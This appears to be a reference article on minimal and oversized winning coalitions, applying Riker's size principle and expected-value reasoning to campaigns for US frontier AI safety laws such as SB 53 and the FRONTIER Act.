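# Minimal Winning and Oversized Coalitions in AI Risk Advocacy

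## Coalitions, voting thresholds and AI risk campaigns

Political scientists have long studied coalition size. People who want a law can gather just enough lawmakers to pass it or more than they need, and each extra supporter may want something in return. Campaigns for laws against severe AI risks face the same choice. These risks include an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping the control of the company that trained it.

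Suppose a campaign has nearly enough votes to pass an AI safety bill in the United States. Another group offers to join if the bill's author drops one section or adds another. Should the campaign accept?

Whether a campaign should make a concession to a group depends mostly on which votes the group can move. A concession here is a change to the measure, or a promise about later conduct, in return for support or weaker opposition. If the group can bring over the last undecided lawmakers, even a large concession may be worthwhile, as long as the remaining bill is still worth passing. If the lawmakers who listen to the group already support the bill, the campaign would be giving something up for votes it already has. Cases in between are harder. Pledged supporters sometimes fail to vote as promised, and well-funded opponents can win others over, so a few spare votes have some value. How much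 is disputed, and the political scientist William Riker took the sceptical view, arguing that coalitions should be no larger than needed.

### Four parties and 51 seats

In a legislature of 100 seats, four parties hold 40, 26, 25 and 9 seats. Each party votes as a bloc, and a measure needs 51 votes to pass. A winning coalition is any set of members large enough to pass a measure under the rules in force. In this example the members are whole parties, and eight combinations of them are winning coalitions.

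| Parties, by seats | Total seats | Kind of winning coalition | Parties it cannot lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 + 25 | 51 | Minimal, and also minimum | Both |
| 40 + 25 | 65 | Minimal | Both |
| 40 + 26 | 66 | Minimal | Both |
| 26 + 25 + 9 | 60 | Oversized | 26 and 25 |
| 40 + 25 + 9 | 74 | Oversized | 40 and 25 |
| 40 + 26 + 9 | 75 | Oversized | 40 and 26 |
| 40 + 26 + 25 | 91 | Oversized | None |
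| All four | 100 | Oversized | None |

A minimal winning coalition is one that would lose if any one member left. *A Special Class of TU games*, from Université Paris-Dauphine, defines this formally with a function v, where v(C) is 1 if the coalition C wins and 0 if it loses. C is minimal winning when v(C) = 1 and removing any single member reduces v to 0. Three pairs of parties meet this definition. Only the pair with 51 seats is the minimum winning coalition, which is the smallest of the minimal ones. The 66-seat pair has 15 votes more than it needs but is still minimal, because the measure would fail if either party left.

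An oversized coalition, also called a surplus coalition, is a winning coalition that could lose at least one member and still win. Every winning coalition that includes the nine-seat party is oversized, because the other members could win without it. Even with the largest party, it has only 49 seats, two short of winning. Malkevitch, in *Weighted Voting Games and Power Indices*, calls such a player a dummy, someone who has votes but belongs to no minimal winning coalition.

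The last column of the table matters more for a campaign than the totals do. Add the nine-seat party to the 66-seat pair and the coalition grows to 75, yet either of the big parties can still bring it down alone. Add the 25-seat party instead and no single party can. Both additions produce an oversized coalition, but only the second protects it against the departure of a party. Moravian University's *A Look at Power* contains a similar case, in which five players vote together and only two of them are "critical", the textbook word for a player whose exit turns a win into a loss. Such a player is a pivotal member: one whose choice decides whether the measure passes. (The nine seats would have some use if individual members of the larger parties broke ranks. The example rules that out by treating every party as a bloc, and real parties are less tidy.)

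A small error in the count can change which partners a campaign needs. If two seats move from the 26-seat party to the largest one, the parties hold 42, 24, 25 and 9. The largest party can then win with any one of the others, and the other three can win together without it. This is the pattern in Paris-Dauphine's four-player illustration. The nine-seat party, which was useless before, is now as useful as the 25-seat party and could reasonably ask for as much. A campaign that has misjudged its support by two votes might make concessions to a partner it did not need, or turn away one that would have decided the vote.

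### Thresholds in American lawmaking

Congress has no single vote threshold for passing a law, so Macmillan's textbook chapter *Voting Systems—Without Weights* lists the winning coalitions directly: a majority of the House, a majority of the Senate and the president, or two-thirds of both houses without the president. If every seat is filled and everyone votes, these are 218 representatives, 51 senators and the president, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. The chapter sets aside the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators hold up most bills until 60 senators vote to end debate.

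These thresholds are separate, and surplus votes at one don't make up for a shortage at another. A bill with 280 votes in the House and 45 in the Senate fails. A campaign can therefore have an oversized coalition in one chamber and too few votes in the other.

Each representative casts one vote, unlike the parties in the example, so every minimal winning coalition within a single chamber is the same size, and minimal and minimum winning coalitions are identical. The two differ again when members vote in groups, behind a party leader or with a caucus.

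A bill normally has to get through committee before a floor vote, and far fewer people decide at that stage. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz cancelled a markup (a session to amend and vote on a bill) before the August 2026 recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation. At the committee stage, a partner whom Cruz trusts could help a coalition more than one with twenty allies elsewhere in the Senate.

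### What the campaigns ask for

Most AI risk bills draw on four requirements, which apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Each bill defines the term in its own way, but California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act both start from a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, then put heavier duties on the richest or biggest-spending companies.

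The mildest requirement is that a company publish a safety plan, usually called a framework, explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The next mildest is that it report serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, according to *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill requires a company to publish its plan and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but does not prescribe how safe a model must be.

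Independent audits go further because outsiders check the company's account of itself. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo a yearly audit, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The very largest would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" with access to unredacted records at any time.

The fourth and strongest requirement is a government power to stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could contest the order at a hearing and in court.

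A fifth issue, preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law), affects the other four. Many campaigners want federal rules to set a minimum that states can add to, while developers and their trade associations generally prefer one national standard. Because the two sides value preemption so differently, it is an obvious thing to trade.

### The main bills

- California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have regulated developers of the largest models, with independent audits and heavier penalties than its successor; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.
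- SB 53, also by Wiener, is the narrower California bill that became law in 2025.
- New York's RAISE Act requires safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident.
- Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, and with it Illinois became the third state with a law on frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records.
- A federal ban on state AI laws came before Congress in 2025, and the Senate struck it out.
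- The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat; Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered its release in June.
- The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, reworks part of that draft and would displace closely related state laws, with SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the named examples.
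- A Senate bill under negotiation between Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would, by Stan's account in September 2026, create a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophe, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws.
- The SAFE AI Act exists as an outline, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced in November; it combines frameworks and incident reports with an emergency power to stop models, and leaves states free to go further.

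### Lawmakers and campaigners

In this field, "coalition" can mean either a legislative coalition or an advocacy coalition. A legislative coalition is made up of the lawmakers who vote for a measure and any executive whose consent it needs. An advocacy coalition is made up of the organisations and people who campaign together for or against the measure. The definitions in the four-party example apply to legislative coalitions. An advocacy coalition has no threshold to reach, so counting its members does not show whether it is "winning".

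AI risk campaigns usually bring together groups with different priorities. Groups founded to work on AI safety, such as Encode and the Secure AI Project, tend to do the drafting and lobbying. Labour unions also join, as do child-safety and parents' groups, whose first concern is often chatbots and social media. Populists in both parties join because they distrust large technology companies. Some developers take part too, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It wrote in support of SB 53 and praised the bill's disclosure rules over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Partners typically differ in this way, and a safety group might regard those mandates as the best part of the earlier bill.

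In September 2026, twenty organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wrote to the leaders of the US Senate (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that preserved state laws. The signers also included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports, the progressive group Demand Progress Action and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Five individuals signed too, among them New York State Assembly member Alex Bores, but none of the signers had a vote in the Senate.

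A letter of support can change votes. A senator who would ignore an AI safety group may listen to an organisation that speaks for conservative families, and a governor may be more willing to sign a bill once a developer has said that it can comply. But a letter only has an effect if it changes what a particular official does. A campaign weighing an offer of support can ask the group which officials it expects to persuade, and then find out where those officials already stand.

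The number of groups supporting a bill does not show which of them mattered or how many legislators will vote for it. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists 56 supporters, but Encode appears among them under three names, and the California Federation of Labor Unions and a single research laboratory at New York University each count as one entry. Several of the groups probably influence the same legislators, in which case each additional group adds little. The State Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0, when 21 votes were enough, and the committee had approved an earlier version 10 to 0.

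The roll call also does not capture opponents' influence on the text of a bill. The same analysis lists nine business organisations as opponents, four of them only "unless amended". Neither tally contains a vote against the bill, yet Wiener later narrowed it to address opponents' concerns.

The FRONTIER Act shows a starker contrast between endorsements and votes. Days after its introduction, *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, announced a "broad coalition" behind the bill and printed ten statements of praise from people at nine organisations. Several included reservations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, for example, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the act the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, but added that passing such legislation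 "still seems like a pretty heavy lift".

The bill had six House sponsors, three from each party, listed in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows its referral to two committees on the day of introduction. Six is far short of 218, a majority of the full House, but it understates the bill's support, since representatives often vote for bills they didn't sponsor. A campaign would have to ask representatives whether they would vote for the bill and what each undecided member wanted in return.

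## Riker's argument that coalitions should be no larger than needed

William Riker made his case for small coalitions in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). He wanted political scientists to work more like economists, deducing predictions from a few stated assumptions and checking them against events. His best-known prediction, the size principle, is that winning coalitions will be just large enough to win.

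Suppose the four parties with 40, 26, 25 and 9 seats have $100 million to divide. Any coalition with at least 51 votes can take all of it, and its members split the money in proportion to their seats, as in a similar puzzle in Scientific American's *Pork Chops*.

| Coalition | 40-seat party | 26-seat party | 25-seat party | 9-seat party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 + 25 | 0 | $51.0m | $49.0m | 0 |
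| 26 + 25 + 9 | 0 | $43.3m | $41.7m | $15.0m |
| 40 + 25 | $61.5m | 0 | $38.5m | 0 |
| 40 + 26 | $60.6m | $39.4m | 0 | 0 |
| 40 + 26 + 25 | $44.0m | $28.6m | $27.5m | 0 |

The 26-seat and 25-seat parties each do best by allying with the other, so they form a coalition and the largest party gets nothing. Adding the nine-seat party would take $15 million from their shares without helping them win, since they already have 51 votes.

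Part of this result depends on the rule for splitting the fund. Without that rule, the largest party could offer the 25-seat party $55 million and keep $45 million, and the 26-seat party could then make one of them a better offer. The bidding could go on indefinitely, and any of the three pairs might form, but no pair has a reason to pay the nine-seat party. The example is therefore good evidence that coalitions will be minimal, but much weaker evidence that the smallest minimal coalition will form. Riker mostly avoided this problem by giving every player equal weight, which makes minimal and minimum winning coalitions the same.

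### What Riker assumed

Riker stated the principle as a theorem and as a looser version he called a sociological law. Both appear in Damiani's *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, a history of Riker's book. The theorem covers zero-sum games with many players, where side payments are possible and players are rational and have perfect information. In such games, Riker wrote, "only minimum winning coalitions occur". According to the sociological law, people in real situations that resemble these games form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning".

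Because of the word "believe," leaders who are unsure of their count can gather extra votes and still fit the looser version. This makes that version more realistic but harder to test because, as Damiani points out, anyone can explain away an oversized coalition by saying its leaders were uncertain.

Riker's theorem treats the prize as fixed by assuming a zero-sum game, in which winners can gain only what losers lose. He took his framework from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. They gave each coalition S a value v(S), the total it can secure for its members. In a zero-sum game, v(S) is the negative of the value of the coalition of everyone else. A coalition of all the players is worth zero because there is nobody left to take from.

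Side payments are transfers between players, which a coalition can use to attract a partner or a player can use to gain entry. Perfect information means everyone knows who has joined and on what terms. Riker had a narrower idea of rationality than most economists did. "What the rational political man wants, I believe, is to win," he wrote. He did not think everyone behaved this way, but he thought political institutions rewarded the people who did.

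The proof starts with a limit on what a coalition can win. Suppose there are n equal players and none can lose more than γ. A coalition of p players has n − p opponents, so it can win at most (n − p)γ. Each new member lowers this limit by γ because the coalition has one fewer opponent to win from. With five players and a maximum loss of 20 each, three players can win up to 40, four can win up to 20, and all five together win nothing.

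This is only an upper limit, and Riker considered three ways a coalition's actual value could change as it grows beyond a majority. If the value falls with every added member, the members do best at the smallest winning size. If it stays the same, they still do best there, because a larger group would share the same amount. If it rises for a while and then falls, the argument rules out only sizes beyond the peak. A partner who increases what the coalition can win may therefore be worth having even when the coalition already has a majority.

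Riker supported his argument with historical examples of very large coalitions that had shrunk. After the War of 1812, the Federalist Party almost disappeared, leaving nearly every American politician in the Democratic-Republican Party. Andrew Jackson became president in 1829 with a following so broad that its members wanted incompatible things. In Riker's telling, Jackson made the coalition useful again by driving some of them out. The story fits the theory, but Riker chose his own cases, and a few large coalitions that broke up do not show how often others lasted.

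### The dispute over the proof

Much of Riker's proof was in words, and Morgenstern, who read the manuscript for Princeton University Press, advised against publishing it. Yale University Press published it instead. In 1971, the political scientist Robert Butterworth published the first major attack on the derivation, asking what a coalition member about to be expelled would do.

Riker's example, which Damiani works through in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, has five players. A coalition of three can win 30 from the other two, a coalition of four can win 20 from the one left out, and all five together win nothing.

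| Arrangement | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C win | 10 | 10 | 10 | −15 | −15 |
| A, B, C and D win, equal shares | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −20 |
| A, B, C and D win, D pays the others 6 each | 11 | 11 | 11 | −13 | −20 |

Suppose the four-member coalition has formed, with equal shares. A, B and C could each gain 5 by expelling D, as Riker predicted. But D would lose 20 if expelled, so D offers each of them 6 to be allowed to stay. All four do better than they would if D left, and the coalition stays one member larger than necessary. Butterworth proposed a weaker principle that limits how many members come out ahead but not the size of the coalition.

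Riker replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*. He argued that if A, B and C receive a total of 33, the example has in effect created a three-member coalition worth 33, when the rules set its value at 30. This is not a very good answer, because A, B and C collect 20 from E and 13 from D, and the rules allow side payments. But he was right that D is an odd partner, since it belongs to the winning side and still loses nearly as much as it would outside.

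Kenneth Shepsle offered a more careful defence in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions* (1974). He objected that neither man had tied his argument to a formal account of which outcomes are stable. He began with von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set, a group of outcomes in which none beats another and every outcome outside the group is beaten by at least one inside it. In Butterworth's game, A, B and C get 10 each in every outcome in the stable set, while D and E together lose 30, with each losing between 10 and 20.

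The stable set gives the payoffs without specifying who is in the coalition. Shepsle therefore required a coalition's members to receive at least as much in total as the coalition is worth. A, B, C and D are worth 20 together, and the first three already have 30, so the coalition meets this requirement only if D loses no more than 10. That happens only at one extreme of the stable set, where E loses the full 20. Shepsle then ruled out the extreme by letting players object to their shares and others answer with rival offers. This left a minimum winning coalition that shared its gains equally.

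Shepsle worked out this result only for five players. He concluded that, without extra assumptions about what players intend and can do, coalitions tend to shrink towards the minimum size but do not necessarily stay there.

Norman Frohlich then worked out when Butterworth's objection applies. Frohlich (1975) argues in *The Instability of Minimum Winning Coalitions* that only minimum winning coalitions will form if the players left outside have nothing to gain from joining forces. Otherwise, larger coalitions are possible.

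Butterworth's example shows why. D and E lose 40 in total if they are isolated (20 each), but only 30 if they act together. A, B and C can profit by separating them, admitting D in return for a payment and leaving E alone. If D and E instead lost 40 whether or not they cooperated, A, B and C could win 40 without either of them, so they would want more than 40 to admit D. The four-member coalition would still win only 20, which would leave D with a loss of more than 20. D would lose only 20 by staying out, so it would refuse.

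Excluded groups in politics can usually help each other by pooling money or lobbying together, so Frohlich's exception probably covers most real cases. But the larger coalition may not last. Richard McKelvey and Richard D. Smith, in an unpublished 1975 paper that Damiani describes, required every group inside a coalition to receive at least what it could win alone. Butterworth's deal fails that test because A, B and D receive 9 between them but could win 30 as a coalition of three, so they have good reason to throw out C.

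McKelvey and Smith proved that the size principle holds for a broad class of games if the players are interchangeable and extra members lower the average winnings. In games where a coalition simply wins or loses, their result is that a winning coalition is either minimal or contains members who would do just as well by staying out.

Whether an extra member can stay therefore depends on how firmly the others are bound to the deal. For a campaign, it matters more who is paying. In Butterworth's example the extra member pays the coalition to let it in, whereas groups that offer to join a campaign usually want the campaign to pay them. His objection gives little support to making concessions to a partner whose votes are unnecessary. (Frohlich noted that the payment could run the other way if a newcomer increased the coalition's winnings.)

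### Majorities in Congress and cabinets in Europe

Russell Hardin doubted that either principle applied to large bodies. In *Hollow Victory* (1976), he argued that Riker's proof worked only for a very restricted class of games. The general problem is enormous because legislators differ from one another, so each of the roughly 10^30 combinations that a hundred senators can form may have its own value. Riker and his co-author Peter Ordeshook, by contrast, had suggested that the principle was especially useful for games with very many players.

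Hardin also used roll calls from the House of Representatives. The political scientist David Koehler had argued that the size principle explained them, but Hardin concluded that Koehler's figures "overwhelmingly" violated it. More than 20% of the votes were nearly unanimous. Hardin estimated that the winning side averaged about 74% of the vote, far above the bare majority that Riker's theorem predicts. He could not calculate the mean exactly because Koehler had grouped his data in bands five percentage points wide.

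Hardin was writing when large majorities were especially common. Ramjug (2024), in *Procedure, Power, and Policy in the Post-Reconstruction United States House of Representatives*, traced the size of the vote for bills at final passage from 1881 to 2021. Most early votes were fairly close. By the 1960s and 1970s, bills typically passed by very large majorities, but since the mid-1990s the most common result has been just over 50% in favor.

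The recent figures fit Riker's argument better, but party conflict could explain them equally well. If the two parties disagree about most things, a bill that suits the majority party will attract few votes from the minority, whether or not the majority's leaders wanted them. Ramjug also left out voice votes and votes under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that the House uses mainly for uncontroversial bills. Including them would add many lopsided results.

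House majorities often exceed 218 because members can no longer choose their preferred bill by the final vote. As Aldrich, Ramjug and Whyman (2024) explain in *Power and Policy in Congress*, members are then comparing the bill with existing law. Many will prefer the bill even if it was written for someone else, and its sponsors may not have had to offer them anything for their votes. A large final majority is therefore weak evidence that the sponsors bargained for more support than they needed.

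Cabinets are a fairer test of the fixed-prize argument because the number of ministries is limited, and a party that joins the government normally takes some that its partners could have had. Improta (2023), in *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe*, examined 698 cabinets in 20 countries between 1945 and 2021. Minimal winning coalitions made up 28.5% and oversized coalitions 31%. The rest were single-party majority governments (16.5%), single-party minority governments (13.4%) and minority governments of several parties (10.5%).

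These numbers count against a theorem that allows only minimum winning coalitions, but less strongly against the idea that parties avoid unnecessary partners. A single-party majority has no surplus partner either, and about 48% of multiparty majority cabinets were minimal. The minimal share also varied greatly by country. It was almost 80% in Austria and Germany, while Switzerland, Spain and Malta had no minimal winning coalitions.

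Improta suggests that parties care about policy as well as office, and that they may want to share the blame during economic crises. Both motives weaken the fixed-prize premise. For example, a party can give up a ministry and still gain from a partner that agrees with it on taxes.

### An AI safety law as the prize

The main benefit of an AI safety law is even less like a fund of money. If the law makes it less likely that an AI model helps someone build a biological weapon, everyone is safer, including the lawmakers who voted against it. Adding a sixtieth senator's vote does not reduce that benefit for the other 59.

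Martin Shubik, the game theorist who reviewed Riker's manuscript for Yale, thought it relied too heavily on zero-sum games, although he expected much of the analysis to hold without them. Riker admitted that not all politics is pure conflict. He defended the zero-sum assumption for elections and votes, which have clear winners and losers, and for disputes that the participants treat as pure conflict.

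Some parts of an AI bill do fit that description. Sponsors compete for credit, and a lawmaker who insists on being lead author takes that position from someone else. Enforcement powers have to go to particular officials. The FRONTIER Act gives its suspension power to the Secretary of Commerce, so a partner who wants another official to hold it is asking the bill's current supporters to give something up. Preemption is probably the closest to zero-sum, since federal law either displaces a given state rule or leaves it in force, but negotiators can still limit its scope or set an expiry date. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft proposed a three-year term.

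Suppose that each party in the four-party example values the law's reduction in risk at $1 billion, regardless of who votes for it, and that the $100 million fund stands for the credit, powers and favourable wording that supporters can divide. If the 26-seat party forms a coalition with only the 25-seat party, it gets $1,051.0 million. If the nine-seat party joins as well, the 26-seat party gets $1,043.3 million, so it still loses about $7.7 million by admitting an unnecessary partner, the same as before.

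The shared benefit makes the law much more valuable, but the reason for excluding anyone depends entirely on what the partners have to divide. If the fund shrank to $10 million, admitting the nine-seat party would cost the 26-seat party less than $1 million, and if there were no fund, the 26-seat party would have no reason to refuse.

Riker's assumption of side payments is a worse fit. A dollar given to one partner costs the others exactly a dollar, but changes to a bill's text involve no such fixed tradeoff. Dropping an audit requirement might benefit a new supporter slightly and deprive existing ones of most of what they wanted, while a clearer definition might please everybody. McKelvey and others showed that when each player wants policy to be close to its own preferred position, a single number may not capture what a coalition is worth. Riker's proof depends on such a number, so a campaign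 cannot use it to decide whether to give up an audit requirement for a vote, even if every other premise holds.

Riker's account of rationality suits a bill's sponsor better than a safety group. The sponsor may be happy to pass a bill without its audit section, but the group may consider the same vote a defeat. A campaign of such groups needs to compare the amended bill with no law, and with what it might pass later, before it counts a majority as a win. Riker also assumes perfect information, but campaigns rarely know exactly how everyone will vote, which is one reason to want a few spare votes.

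Riker's argument holds only as a rule against giving surplus members anything. McKelvey and Smith's result for win-or-lose games allows surplus members as long as they take nothing from the rest. In the original four-party example, the two medium-sized parties can govern with the nine-seat party if the two of them keep the whole $100 million, because neither could then gain by removing it. For a campaign, this means accepting votes that require no concessions and refusing to weaken a bill for votes it does not need. SB 53's 16 spare votes in the California State Senate were a waste only if Wiener made concessions to get them.

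## What a new partner adds and what it costs

A campaign that knows how many votes it has can accept any vote that requires no concessions and make no concessions for votes it does not need. Most campaigns have to decide whether to make concessions before they know the count. A group's support would make the bill somewhat more likely to pass, but the change it wants would make the law somewhat weaker, and nobody knows the exact size of either effect. The rule below is one way to compare them. It is a simplification made for this reference and does not come from the political science literature.

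Suppose a bill passes with probability p and is worth V to the campaign if it becomes law, on a scale where existing law is worth 0 and the original bill is worth 100. A new partner changes the probability to p′ and the value to V′. The campaign should accept the partner if p′V′ is greater than pV.

| | Value if it passes | Chance of passing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bill | 100 | 0.40 | 40 |
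| With the first partner | 75 | 0.60 | 45 |
| With both partners | 65 | 0.65 | 42.25 |

The campaign should accept the first partner, who would raise the total from 40 to 45, and refuse the second, who would lower it to 42.25. Because 42.25 is still more than 40, a campaign that compared every offer with its starting point would accept the second partner by mistake.

The rule also gives the minimum a partner must add to the bill's chance of passing. The first partner's change removes a quarter of the bill's value, so the chance of passing has to rise by a third, from 40% to just over 53%, before the campaign gains anything. The second partner would have had to raise it from 60% to more than 69%. If a bill already has a 90% chance of passing, it is worth giving up no more than a tenth of the bill's value, even for a partner who makes it certain to pass.

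These estimates are rough, and small errors in them can change the decision. If the first partner raised the chance to only 50%, the expected value would be 37.5, and the campaign would have done better alone. Few campaigns can tell a 50% chance from a 60% one. The rule is therefore more useful for working out what a campaign would have to believe to justify adding a partner than for settling close cases.

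Members of a campaign may also disagree about V′. Suppose the first partner wants to drop independent audits, and one safety group thinks the remaining bill is worth 50 rather than 75. For that group, the deal lowers the expected value from 40 to 30. If the group leaves in protest and takes votes with it, the bill's chance of passing falls.

V′ can even be negative. A federal bill that displaced strong state laws and put little in their place might be worse than no bill, in which case each extra vote for it would do harm.

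### Trying again next session

A campaign that loses can usually bring its bill back. Let W be the present value of that later attempt. The original bill is then worth pV + (1 − p)W, because the campaign gets V if it wins now and W if it has to try again. The offer from the first partner looks different depending on W:

| Value of trying again (W) | Original bill | With the first partner | Decision |
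|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 45 | Accept |
| 20 | 52 | 53 | Accept |
| 25 | 55 | 55 | Either |
| 30 | 58 | 57 | Refuse |

If the campaign can try again, losing does less damage, so a partner who lowers the risk of losing is worth less. If the campaign could reintroduce the original bill with the same 40% chance, the second attempt would be worth 40 before allowing for the delay. W would be 20 if the delay halved that value and 30 if it reduced it by a quarter. The decision therefore depends on how much harm the campaign expects in the year or two without a law. People who expect dangerous AI models very soon should accept concessions that more patient people would refuse.

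A concession may affect the next attempt, although the table assumes it doesn't. Once a campaign has publicly accepted a bill without audits, lawmakers may ask why it needs them next year. If W is 20 for a campaign that held firm and 15 for one that gave way, the first partner's offer is worth 51, slightly less than the 52 from going ahead alone. A weak law can also hurt later efforts if lawmakers treat the subject as settled, or help if they find it easier to amend an existing law than to pass a new one. V′ should include either effect.

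### What partners bring

A new partner helps most by winning a vote the bill cannot pass without, usually by persuading a lawmaker who would otherwise have opposed it. Extra votes are less valuable, but they offer some protection if supporters have miscounted or a lawmaker breaks a promise.

Some partners have access to a veto player, a person or body that must agree before the law can change. Suppose a federal bill has a 90% chance of passing the House, a 50% chance of passing the Senate and a 90% chance of getting the president's signature. If these chances are independent, the bill has a 40.5% chance overall. A partner who makes House passage certain raises the overall chance to only 45%, while one who raises the Senate chance to 75% brings it to about 61%. The second partner could ask for a much larger concession and still be the better choice.

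A group that stops opposing a bill can be as useful as one that starts supporting it. It may also need fewer concessions, since it only has to find the law tolerable. Some of SB 53's business opponents objected only "unless amended", which gave Wiener a reason to ask how much opposition each amendment would remove. If a trade association became neutral, lawmakers who liked the bill but did not want a fight with employers in their districts could find it easier to vote for it.

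Other partners bring only a name. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015), in *Partners in Advocacy*, similarly distinguish government officials who sign a letter or issue one press release from those who become recognised leaders on an issue. Officials can sign a letter for almost anyone, but they have time to lead on only a few issues. The same is probably true of organisations. If a group lends its logo and persuades nobody, p′ equals p, and the campaign should give up nothing to include that group.

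A partner's contribution can also depend on who else has joined. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a coalition with members from both parties if they think its bipartisanship makes success more likely. A conservative group with few contacts might therefore still help by encouraging existing members to work harder.

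### What partners charge

The most obvious drawback of a new partner is weaker text, such as a smaller penalty, a higher threshold for coverage or a missing audit section, which lowers V directly. But some requested changes don't lower V. A company's lawyers may point out a definition that would catch university researchers by accident, and correcting it could raise both V and p.

Other partners want to add something. A parents' group might join an AI safety bill in return for a section on chatbots for children. The original provisions would stay, so V could remain at 100 or rise. But the new section would also attract opponents. If the parents' group adds 10 percentage points to a 40% chance of passage and the companies that make those chatbots subtract 15, the expected value falls from 40 to 35 with V at 100. Each extra subject may also send the bill to another committee, with another chair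 to persuade.

Third, a new partner may ask the campaign to promise to refuse later deals. A group that cares most about state laws, for example, might help only if the campaign pledges never to accept preemption. This pledge leaves the bill unchanged but can make the campaign worse off. Suppose there is a 50% chance that opponents will propose a compromise worth 70 with a 90% chance of passing, which gives it an expected value of 63. A campaign that is free to accept the compromise can expect 51.5, the average of 63 and the original bill's 40. If the new partner raises the original bill's chance of passing to 50% but the pledge rules out the compromise, the campaign can expect only 50.

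A promise like this can also help the people who make it. Partners work harder when they do not fear that someone will settle without them, and opponents may make a better offer to a campaign that cannot accept a poor one. In the example, raising the original bill's chance of passing by only two percentage points would reverse the result. Such pledges became important in the 2026 dispute over preemption.

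### Why open statements can have so many signers

A statement with fixed wording avoids most of these drawbacks. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

People could sign the statement or decline, but they could not ask for different wording, so a new signature did not change what earlier signers had agreed to. Nobody could hold out for a concession, because the statement did not need any particular signature. Signing also did not commit anyone to a particular law, and OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on SB 1047 the following year.

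A bill's text stays open until late in negotiations, so every new partner can ask for an amendment, which the existing partners then have to decide whether to accept. The number of pairs who might disagree about a clause rises from 45 with ten partners to 190 with twenty. Some partners also influence votes the bill needs to pass, so they can demand larger concessions.

ARI's September 2026 letter to Senate leaders falls somewhere in between, because its signers had to agree to specific requests. That requirement probably discouraged some groups from signing, but it also made each signature better evidence of which bills the group would support.

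*Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure on federal agencies, treats signing a petition as an act that takes little effort but still reveals how strongly people feel. The study found little evidence that mass campaigns directly made coalitions more successful at changing agency rules. Coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress. Pressure campaigns were associated with more congressional involvement, though legislators disproportionately sided with business-led coalitions, which run few such campaigns. An AI safety campaign can therefore use an open statement to find and impress lawmakers, but it should not expect the signatures to achieve much unless some of those lawmakers act.

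### Do larger or more varied coalitions win more often?

Research on federal agencies has mostly found that larger lobbying coalitions are more successful in rulemaking, the process by which agencies write detailed regulations. *Policy Influence* cites several studies as evidence for this, including Nelson and Yackee (2012). Agencies have to justify their rules with facts and legal arguments, so an extra partner may help by supplying expertise. Legislatures decide by vote and may respond differently.

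*Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz 2017) examined which bills congressional committees mark up or send to the floor, since most bills get no further than committee. It covered 4,757 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. MapLight, an organisation that tracks lobbying, had recorded which groups publicly supported or opposed each one.

He measured variety by counting the industries and causes on each side. Three drug companies count as one interest, while a health insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three. He then subtracted the opponents' total from the supporters' and did the same for the number of organisations. His model controlled for the sponsor's party and committee position, the number of cosponsors, the bill's subject and the total number of groups lobbying on it.

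| Supporters' advantage over opponents | Size of the increase | Change in chance of committee consideration |
|---|---|---|
| More industries and causes | About 18 | 9.3 points higher |
| More organisations | About 43 | 10.8 points lower |

Each row compares bills one standard deviation below and above the average, holding everything else at its average. Campaign contributions from interests on each side had a small and statistically uncertain association with committee consideration.

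The second row describes adding more groups of the same kind, because Lorenz's model holds variety constant. A new supporter also changes the total number of groups and how evenly matched the sides are, which the model accounts for separately. The row therefore doesn't show that every new supporter hurts its side.

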